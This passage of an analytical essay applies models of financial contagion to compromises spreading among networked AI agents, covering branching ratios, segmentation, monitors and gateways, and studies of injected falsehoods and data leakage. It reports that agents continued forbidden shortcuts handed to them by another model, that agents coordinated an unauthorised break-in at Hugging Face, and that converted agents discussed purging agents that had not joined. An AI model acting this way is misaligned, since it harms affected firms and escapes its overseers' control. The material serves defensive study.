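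The effect of cancelling debts also depends on how much a failed bank can still pay. If A's creditors recovered nothing, B and D would each have lost 10 and failed with the circle in place, and cancelling it would have saved B. Veraart proved that when recoveries are zero, a compression that only reduces existing debts never causes a new failure. *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2020) similarly finds that the danger arises when bankruptcy costs are low and banks differ enough from one another. Veraart and Zhang add that Veraart's guarantee can fail when compression creates new debts. In their circle of debts of 8, 10 and 9, the banks could reduce total debt to 2 if the second bank owed 1 to each of the others, but this would give the first bank a new direct claim on the second.

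Even a supervisor who knew all the debts could not easily pick the best ones to cancel. In *Optimal Portfolio Compression for Priority-Proportional Clearing with Defaulting Costs*, Csáji, Mateiu and colleagues (2026) prove that even deciding whether some compression could save one particular bank is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also give a fast method for checking whether any compression would limit defaults to a single bank, and a slower one that searches for the compression that saves the most banks.

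### What nets between agents

Agents can net payment obligations to each other as banks do. If the retailer in the five-firm case owes the carrier $5,000 for deliveries and the carrier owes the retailer $3,000 for damaged goods, their agents can settle both debts with a single payment of $2,000. An attacker who diverts that payment gets $2,000 instead of $5,000. Agents could also net other claims in a common unit, such as hours of computing time, if the contract allows one claim to offset the other.

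Reasoning from the bank models, though not any finding about deployed agents, suggests that two agents' powers to harm each other do not cancel out as opposing exposures can. Suppose the retailer's agent could do 100 worth of damage to the carrier by cancelling bookings, and the carrier's agent could do 90 worth to the retailer by misdirecting payments. While both firms control their agents, each has a reason not to attack, which is the kind of deterrence Buterin relies on. But an attacker who takes over the carrier's agent does not care whether the retailer retaliates against the carrier. Retaliation would not repair the retailer's damage either, so the retailer could still lose the full 90.

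If each agent has a 1 percent chance of being compromised and then doing all the damage it can, the expected damage is roughly 1 percent of 190, or 1.9. Two banks with debts of 100 and 90, a 1 percent chance each of failing, and no recoveries would have an expected loss of only 0.1 after netting. Anyone who measured the danger in a network by the balance of power between its agents would therefore badly underestimate it, unless deliberate aggression by the owners were the only threat.

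Removing an unnecessary link between agents should be safer than cancelling a debt between banks. Compression harmed D because B no longer took its share of a fixed loss. Agents that receive a planted falsehood don't divide the harm among themselves, so protecting the retailer's agent doesn't increase the harm to the supplier's agent. The exception is a link that helps an agent check what it hears, because losing an independent source makes the agent rely more on those that remain.

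Nagaraj and Lee do use netting to measure the risk from agents, but they set an agent's capacity for harm against the controls around that same agent. Their containment-mismatch index adapts an index that economists developed to compare the cash a bank could raise in a crisis with the money its creditors could withdraw. For agent k, a kind of harm j and a state of the world s, the index is

M<sub>kj</sub>(s) = w<sup>e</sup><sub>kj</sub>(s) ρ<sub>kj</sub> − w<sup>c</sup><sub>kj</sub>(s) γ<sub>kj</sub>.

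Here ρ is the most harm of that kind the agent could do, and γ is the harm its controls could prevent or reverse in time. The weight w<sup>e</sup> measures how much of the potential harm becomes active in state s, and w<sup>c</sup> measures how much of the containment still works. A positive result means exposure exceeds containment.

Suppose a purchasing agent could misdirect payments worth 100, and its firm has controls that could stop or recover 80. On an ordinary day, perhaps 30 percent of the exposure is active and 90 percent of the containment works, so the index, which subtracts working containment from active exposure, is 30 − 72 = −42. During an attack, 90 percent of the exposure may be active while overloaded reviewers provide only 40 percent of the containment, which raises the index to 90 − 32 = 58. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an average over ordinary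 days would mislead. Because the same bad state can increase exposure and weaken containment, Nagaraj and Lee judge the agent by its average mismatch in the worst states.

They allow netting only within one kind of reversible harm, so spare capacity to recover payments cannot offset a privacy breach. They acknowledge that measuring exposure and containment in the same unit is an assumption even for one kind of harm. They exclude irreversible harm from netting, and the institution instead caps its probability.

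When Nagaraj and Lee add up the index over a fleet of agents, opposite mismatches cancel out. If one agent has a mismatch of −50 and another of +50, the total is zero, although the first agent's unused controls may do nothing to restrain the second. This conflicts with their own argument that containment isn't interchangeable the way capital is. Adding only the positive mismatches would avoid the problem, unless the agents share the controls, as when one team of reviewers serves them all.

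### Shared gateways and monitors

A company can make its agents share controls by sending all their messages and requests through one gateway, or by having one monitor watch them all. On a diagram, a gateway looks much like a clearing house. It reduces the number of links among fifty agents from 1,225, when they all deal with one another directly, to 50. The gateway's operator can also block a compromised agent in one place instead of asking 49 others to stop trusting it.

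A gateway is less like a clearing house than it looks in the diagram. A clearing house takes on the dealers' debts, so if one dealer fails, the others still have a claim on the clearing house, which holds collateral and usually has guarantees from its members. A gateway that forwards the carrier's false message unchanged leaves the retailer's agent as exposed as before. To offer similar protection, it would have to take responsibility for what it passes on, for instance by holding back any change of bank details until the supplier confirms it.

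Both arrangements add one point on which everyone depends. Duffie and Zhu calculate that with ten dealers and five equally risky classes, a dealer's expected exposure to a clearing house for one class is 50 percent larger than its exposure to any single partner. They call the failure of a clearing house "far more toxic" than a dealer's, and list failures in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. Their measure of exposure leaves this danger out, so a clearing house that lowers exposure by that measure could still make the system less safe. A compromised gateway might be even worse, because it could send forged instructions to every agent in the name of any other. Protecting the gateway is therefore a priority. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also miss the attacks that deceive them.

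Duffie and Zhu's result suggests a further risk when each gateway covers only part of what agents do. If one gateway handles messages and another handles payments, both may fail to detect that a large payment follows a sudden change of account number. A dealer that moves a contract to a clearing house can no longer net it with the original partner. Agents don't face that trade-off, since the retailer's agent can receive its messages through a gateway and still call the supplier before it changes the account number.

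## When a compromise keeps spreading from agent to agent

Every agent that trusts the carrier's agent receives the whole lie about the supplier's account, whereas a failed bank's creditors divide its shortfall among them. Whether the lie dies out depends on the branching ratio, which is the average number of other agents each deceived agent goes on to deceive. Epidemiologists have long used a similar number for infectious diseases.

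### The branching ratio

Suppose that agents have c links each on average, placed at random, and that a compromised agent passes the compromise along any one link with probability q. It then compromises

β = cq

others on average, and β is the branching ratio. (A compromised agent gains nothing by sending the compromise back the way it came, which leaves it one link fewer. But a compromise also tends to reach agents with more links than average, and in a random network the two corrections cancel.)

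With four links and q = 0.2, β is 0.8. The first agent compromises 0.8 others on average, those compromise another 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. The total is about the same in a network of a thousand agents or a million. With q = 0.5, β is 2, and the number of newly compromised agents doubles each round until few uncompromised agents are left.

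To find where such an outbreak stops, let S be the share of agents that it finally reaches. Of an agent's c links, a share S leads to compromised agents, and each of those passes the compromise on with probability q. On average, then, βS links bring the compromise to any given agent. In a large random network the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of zero is e<sup>−βS</sup>. An agent escapes only if the number is zero, so

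S = 1 − e<sup>−βS</sup>.

When β is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, so the outbreak reaches a negligible share of a large network. When β is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which is 0.31 for β = 1.2, 0.64 for β = 1.6 and about 0.80 for β = 2. Small changes in β have large effects near the threshold. For agents with four links, raising q from 0.25 to 0.30 turns a network with no large outbreaks into one where an outbreak can reach nearly a third of the agents.

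*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) gives the standard derivation for networks, using a branch of physics called percolation theory. The method is to decide in advance whether each link would transmit and erase the links that would not, rather than follow the outbreak over time. The outbreak is then every agent the starting agent can reach along the remaining links. Above the threshold, one giant cluster of connected agents appears, and S is its size. Nagaraj and Lee apply this result to AI agents. In their simulation of 4,000 agents, outbreak sizes above the threshold differed from the formula by only 0.005 on average.

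Even above the threshold, a large outbreak is not certain, because the starting agent may lie outside the giant cluster. With β = 2, a random start sets off a large outbreak about 80 percent of the time. Someone who has watched one planted message die out has therefore learned little. Kenah and Robins corrected this part of Newman's account in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*. His threshold and final size hold, but his probability of a large outbreak is wrong if some nodes stay infectious longer than others. Agents surely differ in this way, since an operator may reset one within a minute, before it passes anything on, and leave another unchecked for a month.

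### Busy agents and links that nobody counted

The average number of links is misleading when a few agents have many more than the rest. Newman's general formula replaces c with the average of k(k − 1) divided by the average of k, where k is an agent's number of links. In a large network where 90 percent of agents have two links and 10 percent have twenty, the average is 3.8 links. With q = 0.1, the simple formula gives β = 0.38, well below 1, but the correct value is 1.05. A compromise easily reaches the highly connected agents and can then spread from them to many others. Newman finds that in some networks with extreme hubs, no precaution short of stopping transmission entirely keeps β below 1.

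Loops cause an error in the other direction. The percolation results are exact only for networks without loops, according to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). If the carrier's neighbours also talk to one another, some of their attempts to pass on the lie reach agents it has already reached, so the formula overstates the spread. The formula suits large, loosely connected populations better than a team of six in which everyone talks to everyone.

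Operators may also not know how many links their agents have. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined how researchers run many agents side by side on separate tasks. One popular tool puts each agent in its own software container, but under the tool's default settings, Wu and colleagues could start a small service in one container and read fresh text from it in another. They supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that a link exists but not whether an agent would find it.

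Wu and colleagues describe an incident in which agents run by OpenAI coordinated through an unauthorised message board while some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. If every participant read every post on a board that size, a one-in-a-thousand chance of each post converting each reader would push β above 1. However, nobody has established that the agents converted one another. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents may have received common instructions or found the board independently.

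### How readily agents take up what they receive

The other part of the branching ratio, q, can be high even among agents that seldom misbehave on their own. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in which a forbidden shortcut was available. On ordinary versions of the tasks, the agents took a forbidden action in 0 to 5 percent of cases, depending on the model. When they had to continue a record of work in which another model had already started taking the shortcut, they did so in 40 to 95 percent of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more than when the researchers simply asked for the harmful action.

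These figures are probably near the upper end of what q could be. The researchers presented the record as the agent's own work in progress, and a message from another firm's agent should carry less authority. They also tested only a single handover, so they did not observe a chain of agents compromising one another.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, did follow chains. They used a language model to breed ideas that agents would adopt and pass on, such as a deep concern for whales or a belief in AI supremacy. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. Each newly converted agent then met another. If a meeting converts the other agent with probability p, the idea spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others. This is the condition β > 1 with meetings in place of links.

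Some ideas survived ten such meetings, but many changed. A message about the rights of AI systems turned into a vague promise to treat each new mind as real, and one about America's technological dominance became a remark about the computers that the agents ran on. As the content faded, the share of agents converted did not fall, and the habit of passing something on stayed just as strong. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an idea kept its content better if it included an order to copy it word for word. A false account number would probably survive unchanged too, since agents copy account numbers exactly as part of their work, but an elaborate argument for misbehaving might not.

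The same experiments are somewhat reassuring about q. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. In a team of six coding agents, the belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. All of these models are at least a generation old, and nobody has tested the warning against an attacker who knows its wording and tries to evade it.

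### Dividing the network

If β stays above 1, a firm can still limit an outbreak by segmentation. With m equal parts that a compromise cannot cross, an outbreak from a single starting point reaches at most S/m of the agents. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the effect for β = 2:

| Number of sealed parts | Largest outbreak from one starting point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of all agents |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 20% |
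| 8 | 10% |
| 16 | 5% |

Agents in the affected part are no safer, since four-fifths of them are still compromised. The calculation assumes that each agent keeps the same number of links, all now within its own part. Cutting a random network in half would work better, because each agent would lose half its links, β would drop from 2 to 1, and large outbreaks would cease. But firms tend to draw boundaries around agents that already work together. Few links cross these boundaries, so β hardly falls inside them, and S/m is the more cautious estimate.

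Segmentation limits the spread from each starting point, so an attacker who starts an outbreak in every part still reaches the full 80 percent. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI to make it easy to find that many ways in. Segmentation is therefore most useful against accidents, which usually begin in one place, and against attackers who can't choose their starting points freely.

A boundary also has to cut every kind of link. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared passwords and tools, from links along which one agent can simply ask another to do something. Suppose an agent has c′ links of the latter kind and each request succeeds with probability p. The branching ratio is then

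β = cq + c′p.

A technical ratio of 0.8 is too low to cause a large outbreak on its own, but if persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet. If persuasion alone had a ratio above 1, sealing off only the technical links would leave a large outbreak possible, however many parts the fleet was divided into. The five firms in the invented case are in this position because they share no passwords but read each other's messages all day.

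Adding the two terms is right only if an agent that was talked into a harmful act can then spread the compromise in both ways. If it can only talk others into the same act, the larger of the two numbers determines whether the compromise keeps spreading, and the fleet with 0.8 and 0.4 is safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the sum usually fits agents that share a workspace, where the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read.

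### Enough links to check a claim, few enough to contain it

Removing links has a price, because agents also use them to find out what is true. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, combine the two effects in one model, which follows a single false claim that someone could check. At any moment an agent is in one of four states:

- it has not met the claim and holds no correction;
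- it has received the claim but has not repeated it;
- it asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true;
- it has rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An agent that receives the claim may immediately adopt or reject it, and one that adopts it may later be corrected. An agent can also verify the facts before it hears the falsehood. For example, the retailer's agent might have just confirmed the supplier's account number. An agent can lose a correction, such as when an operator clears its memory, and is then susceptible to the claim again. Niu and colleagues assign the states from what agents write in their messages, so they don't need a theory of what an agent believes.

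If every agent has k links, the branching ratio in this model is

β = k × t × a.

Here t is how much exposure one agent causes along one link before somebody corrects it, and a is the chance that exposure leads to adoption. Quick correction lowers t, and checking in advance and rejecting on receipt both lower a. For networks where some agents have more links than others, Niu and colleagues replace k with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. This is a kind of average number of links that gives extra weight to well-connected agents, and it is never below the ordinary average.

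But agents must also be right often enough when nobody is spreading falsehoods. Each agent forms its own opinion, collects one from each neighbour and goes with the majority. If each opinion is independent and has a 65 percent chance of being correct, an agent with two links is right 72 percent of the time and one with four links 76 percent. To reach 90 percent, an agent needs 17 opinions including its own, which means at least 16 links.

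Niu and colleagues work this through for 32 agents with t = 0.12. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim | Links needed for 90% reliability | β reaches 1 at | Numbers of links that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | 50 links | 16 to 31 (all that 32 agents allow) |
| 1/3 | 16 | 25 links | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 16 | 12.5 links | none |

In the last case, no arrangement of the links can bring the branching ratio β below 1. Niu and colleagues prove that among all networks in which every agent has at least 16 links, β is lowest when every agent has exactly 16, and even then it is 1.28. But an operator can lower the chance a. If half the agents already held a correction when the claim arrived, a would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and β would stay below 1 with anywhere from 16 to 24 links per agent.

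The required minimum is the weaker part of the model. Agents built on the same foundation model tend to make the same mistakes, so 17 opinions from them may provide much less evidence than 17 independent ones. But an agent may also need fewer neighbours if it has a reliable source. If a phone call to the supplier gives the right answer nine times out of ten, the retailer's agent can reach 90 percent accuracy with that call alone.

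The threshold is also less sharp in a small network than the table suggests. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of a claim spreading among 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted it. With a = 1/3 and 16 links, β is 0.64, yet 4.6 percent of runs led to an outbreak. With 30 links, β is 1.2, and 19.6 percent did. With a = 2/3, the outbreak rate rose from 26.6 percent at 16 links to 58.4 percent at 30. A designer who wants outbreaks to be rare in a group of this size would have to keep β well below 1.

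### When each sender has a fixed amount of influence

So far, every added link has carried as much exposure as the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also consider senders with a fixed total influence, b, which they divide equally among their links. Each link then carries t = b/k, and the branching ratio becomes

β = k × (b/k) × a = ab.

The number of links cancels out because doubling it gives a falsehood twice as many possible recipients, each half as likely to receive it. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for any pattern of links, however uneven, as long as every agent can send to someone and all are equally susceptible. Newman had earlier found a related result. In his version, a node's chance of infecting each neighbour is inversely proportional to its number of neighbours, so it infects at most one other on average, and no epidemic can start.

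The pattern of links still affects how a compromise spreads after it starts. In the simulations with a fixed total, when a was 2/3, β was 1.2 at every degree, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 percent.

A bank that splits a fixed sum of lending among more borrowers resembles such a sender, but the outcome is different. In the example based on Gai and Kapadia's work, lending to six borrowers instead of four made a bank safe from any single borrower's failure, because a bank survives any loss smaller than its buffer. Splitting an agent's influence leaves β unchanged, because in this model an agent that is half as likely to hear a lie is also half as likely to adopt it. Agents would behave more like banks if they ignored a claim until several sources had repeated it.

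For most software agents, a fixed amount of influence per link is the more realistic assumption, since sending a message to a hundred recipients takes little more effort than sending it to one. An operator could instead fix each agent's total influence by capping how many messages it may send. The cap would do little where agents can post to a shared board, because one post reaches every reader.

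### A test with six agents

Niu and colleagues tested their prediction about added links with six copies of grok-4.3, xAI's language model. They connected the copies in a ring, in a network where each copy had four links, and in a complete network, where every copy was linked to every other. The test used 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source for the right answer, labelled with a reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers made one agent spread the wrong answer in a report with a reliability of 0.80.

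| Links per agent | Neighbours who adopted the false answer, on average | Share of exposed neighbours who adopted it | Share of the other five agents finally reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The last column covers only 12 of the 36 questions, because the researchers stopped the others after the first round. As predicted, more links led to more adoptions in the first round. The added links exposed more neighbours to the false answer, but each exposed neighbour was as likely to adopt it as with fewer links.

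The experiment provides little evidence about how gullible the model is, because in all 420 decisions grok-4.3 trusted whichever source had the higher label and answered that it was unsure when the labels were equal. Two of the six private sources had labels below 0.80, so the same two agents in each group would always adopt the false answer if it reached them. All the results in the table can be calculated from this. In the complete network, an average of 1.67 agents adopted the false answer in the first round, but it spread no further because no agent that could be misled was left. The experiment did not test the other half of the theory, that agents need a minimum number of links to be reliable.

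### NotPetya

Computer networks offer a much larger case, though one without AI agents. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released a program called NotPetya to cripple organisations in Ukraine. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) recounts that it entered through a back door the attackers had planted in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine widely used for their tax reports. NotPetya infected most companies operating in the country and spread through Ukrainian subsidiaries into the networks of multinational firms.

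Inside those networks, NotPetya spread without human help using two tools. EternalBlue, which hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz, which a French researcher created in 2011 (Columbia SIPA, 2022), collected passwords from the memory of an infected machine. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but many firms had not installed it everywhere. One unpatched computer could supply passwords that let NotPetya log in to patched ones. A firm that counted only its unpatched machines would have badly underestimated the branching ratio. An operator of AI agents would make a similar mistake by counting the technical links between agents and forgetting that agents can persuade each other.

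The trusted software also gave the attackers a starting point inside each company that used it, so the boundaries between companies did not contain the damage. Boundaries within a company may have limited it more effectively. The advertising group WPP reported costs of about $15 million, limited because its systems were not fully integrated. Merck, a drug maker with a little over twice WPP's assets, lost about $670 million. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two firms differ in many other ways. The shipping company Maersk, which had nearly one-fifth of the world's shipping capacity, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days and estimated its losses at about $300 million.

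Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with combined costs of about $1.8 billion. By their conservative estimate, these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, four times as much, because deliveries and services failed to arrive. Unlike the malware, however, these losses could be absorbed. Customers with several suppliers suffered much less, and many got through by using up cash and drawing on bank credit. The economists found no significant effect on the customers' own customers.

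## Experiments on how connected language models pass on errors

A language model that hears a false claim from another agent can repeat it, ignore it or correct it, and the outcome may depend on what other agents tell it. NotPetya, by contrast, reached every machine in the same form, and the machines had no way to evaluate it. Since 2024, researchers have connected language models in different patterns, made one of them give wrong answers, and counted how often the others went along. Most of these groups have about six members and answer exam questions, which is very different from five firms moving money. But the experiments measure things that are only assumed in the network models.

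### One attacker among six agents

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) connected six copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five patterns. One copy was an attacker that kept arguing for wrong answers. Each agent first answered a question alone, then read its neighbours' answers and answered again, for ten turns in all. Before they heard from the attacker, the five honest agents got about 94 percent of the factual questions right, 64 percent of the common-sense questions and 87 percent of the school maths problems. The table gives their scores after the last turn.

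| Pattern | Facts | Common sense | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84% | 65% | 84% |
| Ring | 78% | 61% | 84% |
| Tree | 75% | 57% | 83% |
| Star | 67% | 54% | 85% |
| Complete network | 80% | 58% | 86% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that better-connected groups are more vulnerable to misinformation. The complete network, which has the most links, fits this conclusion poorly. It came second on facts and first on maths, though the differences in maths are too small to mean much.

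The attacker's position probably matters more. The centrality scores that Yu and colleagues report for the star fit a network with the attacker at the hub and the outer agents also linked in a ring, rather than a plain star. Their scores for the chain fit an attacker at one end. So the attacker had the best position in the star and the worst in the chain. In the star, one of the three answers that each honest agent read came from the attacker, compared with one of five in the complete network. In the chain, only one honest agent read the attacker's answers.

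Yu and colleagues also increased the number of attackers in the maths task. The complete network had done best with one attacker, but its accuracy fell from 89 percent with no attackers to 44 percent with five. This resembles the complete network of banks, which dilutes a small loss and spreads a large one, although the advantage with one attacker was slight. The chain did best in five of the six comparisons. Adding honest agents helped little, and in the facts task the star's score fell from 75 to 71 percent when the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine.

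Later studies support the idea that distance from an attacker protects an agent. They are much less kind to the general claim about connectivity.

### Removing links step by step

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues changed the number of links more gradually. They gave six copies of GPT-3.5 different roles and had them answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and in the full network each agent heard from all the agents before it. Shen and colleagues removed links from this network at random until only a chain was left, in which each agent heard from just one earlier agent.

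For each network, the researchers took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. The planted error had the largest effect in the full network and up to 19 percent less effect in the chain. They then took 500 questions that the group had answered wrongly and gave one agent the right answer. The effect was 10.5 percent larger in the full network than in the chain, so the links that spread errors also spread correct answers.

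These percentages don't compare how often the answer flipped. Shen and colleagues use a score that gives less weight to well-connected agents:

score = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> / √d<sub>i</sub>

Here N is the number of agents, f<sub>i</sub> is how often changing agent i's answer flips the group's, and d<sub>i</sub> is the agent's number of links. In the full network, every agent has five links and a weight of 0.45. The average weight in the chain is 0.80, so the chain would have scored much higher if the flip rates were equal. It scored 19 percent lower, so planted errors must have flipped its answer less than half as often as they flipped the full network's. After the same correction, a planted right answer is about twice as effective in the full network as in the chain. These estimates assume that all six agents had equal influence and that the published percentages are relative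 changes, but they suggest that the headline figures understate the links' effect.

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that Shen and colleagues chose the questions separately for each network. This complicates comparison between the networks, because if the full network answered some hard questions correctly by a narrow margin, its question set would contain more answers that a single error could flip.

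If extra links double the influence of both right and wrong answers, whether they help depends on how often the influential agent is right. Shen and colleagues accordingly found the highest accuracy at a moderate number of links. They recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, and they built a program that tries to predict which agents will be accurate on each question. Two existing programs for removing unhelpful links had done no better than a random network with a moderate number of links. Adding links around accurate agents is risky when there is an attacker, because a compromised agent may have an excellent record. For example, the retailer's agent trusted the carrier's agent because it had sent a thousand correct messages.

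### What sparse groups lose

Removing links can also leave a group with wrong or missing knowledge. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that removed one agent and some links from a group. In one example, the remaining agents already shared the same error, so reducing communication could not correct it. In another, the smaller group lost knowledge it needed, and its only remaining path passed on a wrong, overly literal reading of the question.

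Larger groups have trouble reaching agreement without many links. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports tests with 4 to 100 agents that could send messages only to their neighbours. Of the network patterns tested, only the complete network, in which every agent is linked to every other, reached consensus consistently. Sparse links also make defence harder, because a group that cannot agree on which agent is compromised will struggle to exclude it.

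### Agreeing on a word, and overturning it

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies agreement among 1,000 to 100,000 agents playing a naming game. When two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if they pick the same one. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. One word usually takes over, even though nobody asks the population to agree.

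Querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much, so Passaro and colleagues used recorded probabilities of which word GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 each pick after every possible set of memories. They compared a complete network with networks in which agents had four to nine links on average.

For three of the four models, denser networks agreed faster. QwQ agents with four links each took 1.3 to 12 times as long to agree as those in a complete network, depending on the words, while those with 16 links took at most 1.8 times as long. With Llama, the fourth model, the order fully reversed for three pairs of words, so sparser networks agreed faster. For three other pairs, the pattern of links made no clear difference. On "young" and "old", complete networks of 1,000 or more Llama agents never settled, although smaller ones could. Networks of the same large sizes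 always settled when each agent had four fixed neighbours.

Passaro and colleagues then let a population of 10,000 settle on one word and added committed agents that always used the other. They measured how many committed agents it took to overturn the settled word in at least half of the runs. In the network with the most uneven numbers of links, the median number needed was 3 percent of the population when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest links. For every model and pair of words, overturning the settled word from the hubs never took more committed agents than from the other positions.

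The three medians probably all reflect the attackers' need to fill about a sixth of the places in the population's conversations. The best-connected 2.5 percent of agents in this network have about 55 links each, against an average of 8.6, so they fill about 16 percent of those places. A random 16 percent of agents fills the same share, and the 35 percent with the fewest links fill roughly as much. If hubs matter because they talk more, limiting how much any one agent can say would remove most of their value to an attacker. The experiment measures only how many agents an attacker needs, not how hard they are to take over, and an operator may well guard a hub better than the rest.

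With random placement, the number of links affected the models differently. The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a word. A model's preferred word is the one that usually won in the complete network.

| Model | Preferred word, four links each | Preferred word, complete network | Other word, four links each | Other word, complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
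| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In most cases the complete network was harder to overturn, the opposite of what *NetSafe* would suggest. A likely reason is that attackers can dominate a small neighbourhood by chance. If 13 percent of agents are attackers and every agent has four neighbours, attackers make up at least half the neighbours of about 8 percent of agents. These agents can change first and then help convert others. In a complete network, everyone meets attackers only 13 percent of the time. The complete network's advantage depends on agents needing repeated contact before they change. An agent that believes a false account number the first time it hears it gets no protection from the honest majority.

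Llama again behaved differently, in that its preferred words were easier to overturn in the complete network. For six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents among 10,000 could overturn the less preferred word. Some words, however, survived until at least 95 percent of the population was committed to the alternative. An estimate of how many attackers a group can withstand is therefore nearly useless unless it specifies the model and the convention.

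### Leaked private data

Unlike a false answer, a secret does its harm when it reaches one particular agent, even if no other agent repeats it. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a group of four to six an invented private document and had another agent try to obtain its details while the whole group worked on a related question that did not require them. The documents contained 104 private items in total. The table shows the percentage of these items recovered within ten rounds in groups of six.

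| Pattern | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Star with an outer ring | 23.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Star | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Ring | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

For Llama and DeepSeek, the complete network leaked most and the chain least. The order is less clear for the two GPT models, where most of the differences amount to one or two of the 104 items. Liu and colleagues also average over kinds of position, which exaggerates the risk in the star because most pairs there consist of two outer agents, which leaked much less to each other than to the hub. Counting every pair equally lowers Llama's figure for the star from 23 to 18 percent, about the same as for the ring.

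The distance between the two agents explains most of the pattern. In the chain, when the agent at one end held the secret, Llama leaked 22 percent of the items to its neighbour, then 13, 6, 4 and 1 percent to the agents further along. Each extra step cut the leak roughly in half. Neighbours leaked at similar rates whatever the network's shape, about 22 to 28 percent in both the complete network and the chain, and 29 percent in the ring. Dense networks seem to leak more mainly because more of their agents are directly connected.

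Most leaks occurred in the first three or four rounds, so a monitor that needs ten rounds to detect an intruder would be too late to prevent them. Times and places leaked most readily, personal names rarely, and official identity numbers almost never, which suggests that the models' safety training protected the most obviously sensitive items.

### Groups that correct their members

Safety training also seems to explain the best evidence that groups can resist an attacker. In another test, Yu and colleagues had one of six agents argue that prejudiced statements were acceptable. The honest agents' accuracy in recognising prejudice stayed above 99 percent in every pattern, and they influenced the attacker instead. Its own share of right answers rose from 5 to 23 percent in the complete network, where more links gave the honest majority more chances to correct it, but never exceeded 11 percent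 in the tree. Models learn to recognise prejudice before they join a group, so this resistance may not extend to errors they can't recognise, such as a new account number that looks like any other.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how self-spreading ideas move among agents and found several further obstacles to contagion. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Adoption was low in a team of six when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea on. Agents with a coding job were harder to recruit than idle ones, mostly because they got distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. Ordinary self-spreading messages failed on a simulated social network, where unrelated posts competed for attention. A search of posts on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, turned up several attempts, none very successful.

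When an infected agent met one whose instructions contained a short warning about such ideas, the warned agent often persuaded it to delete the idea from its own files. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to agents defending each other. In this experiment, corrections travel along the same links as the ideas they remove, so a new link could make a group safer. Papadopoulos and colleagues failed to breed messages that would get past the warning, though their breeding method was simple.

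But a model that resists one kind of message can still be vulnerable to another. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the belief in AI supremacy, was about as easy to recruit in the chains as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when the message asked an agent to carry out a concrete action and pass the request on. In teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, where a harmful ideology did take hold, converted agents often discussed isolating or purging those that had not joined, so agents policing each other is reassuring only if the agents doing it have not been converted.

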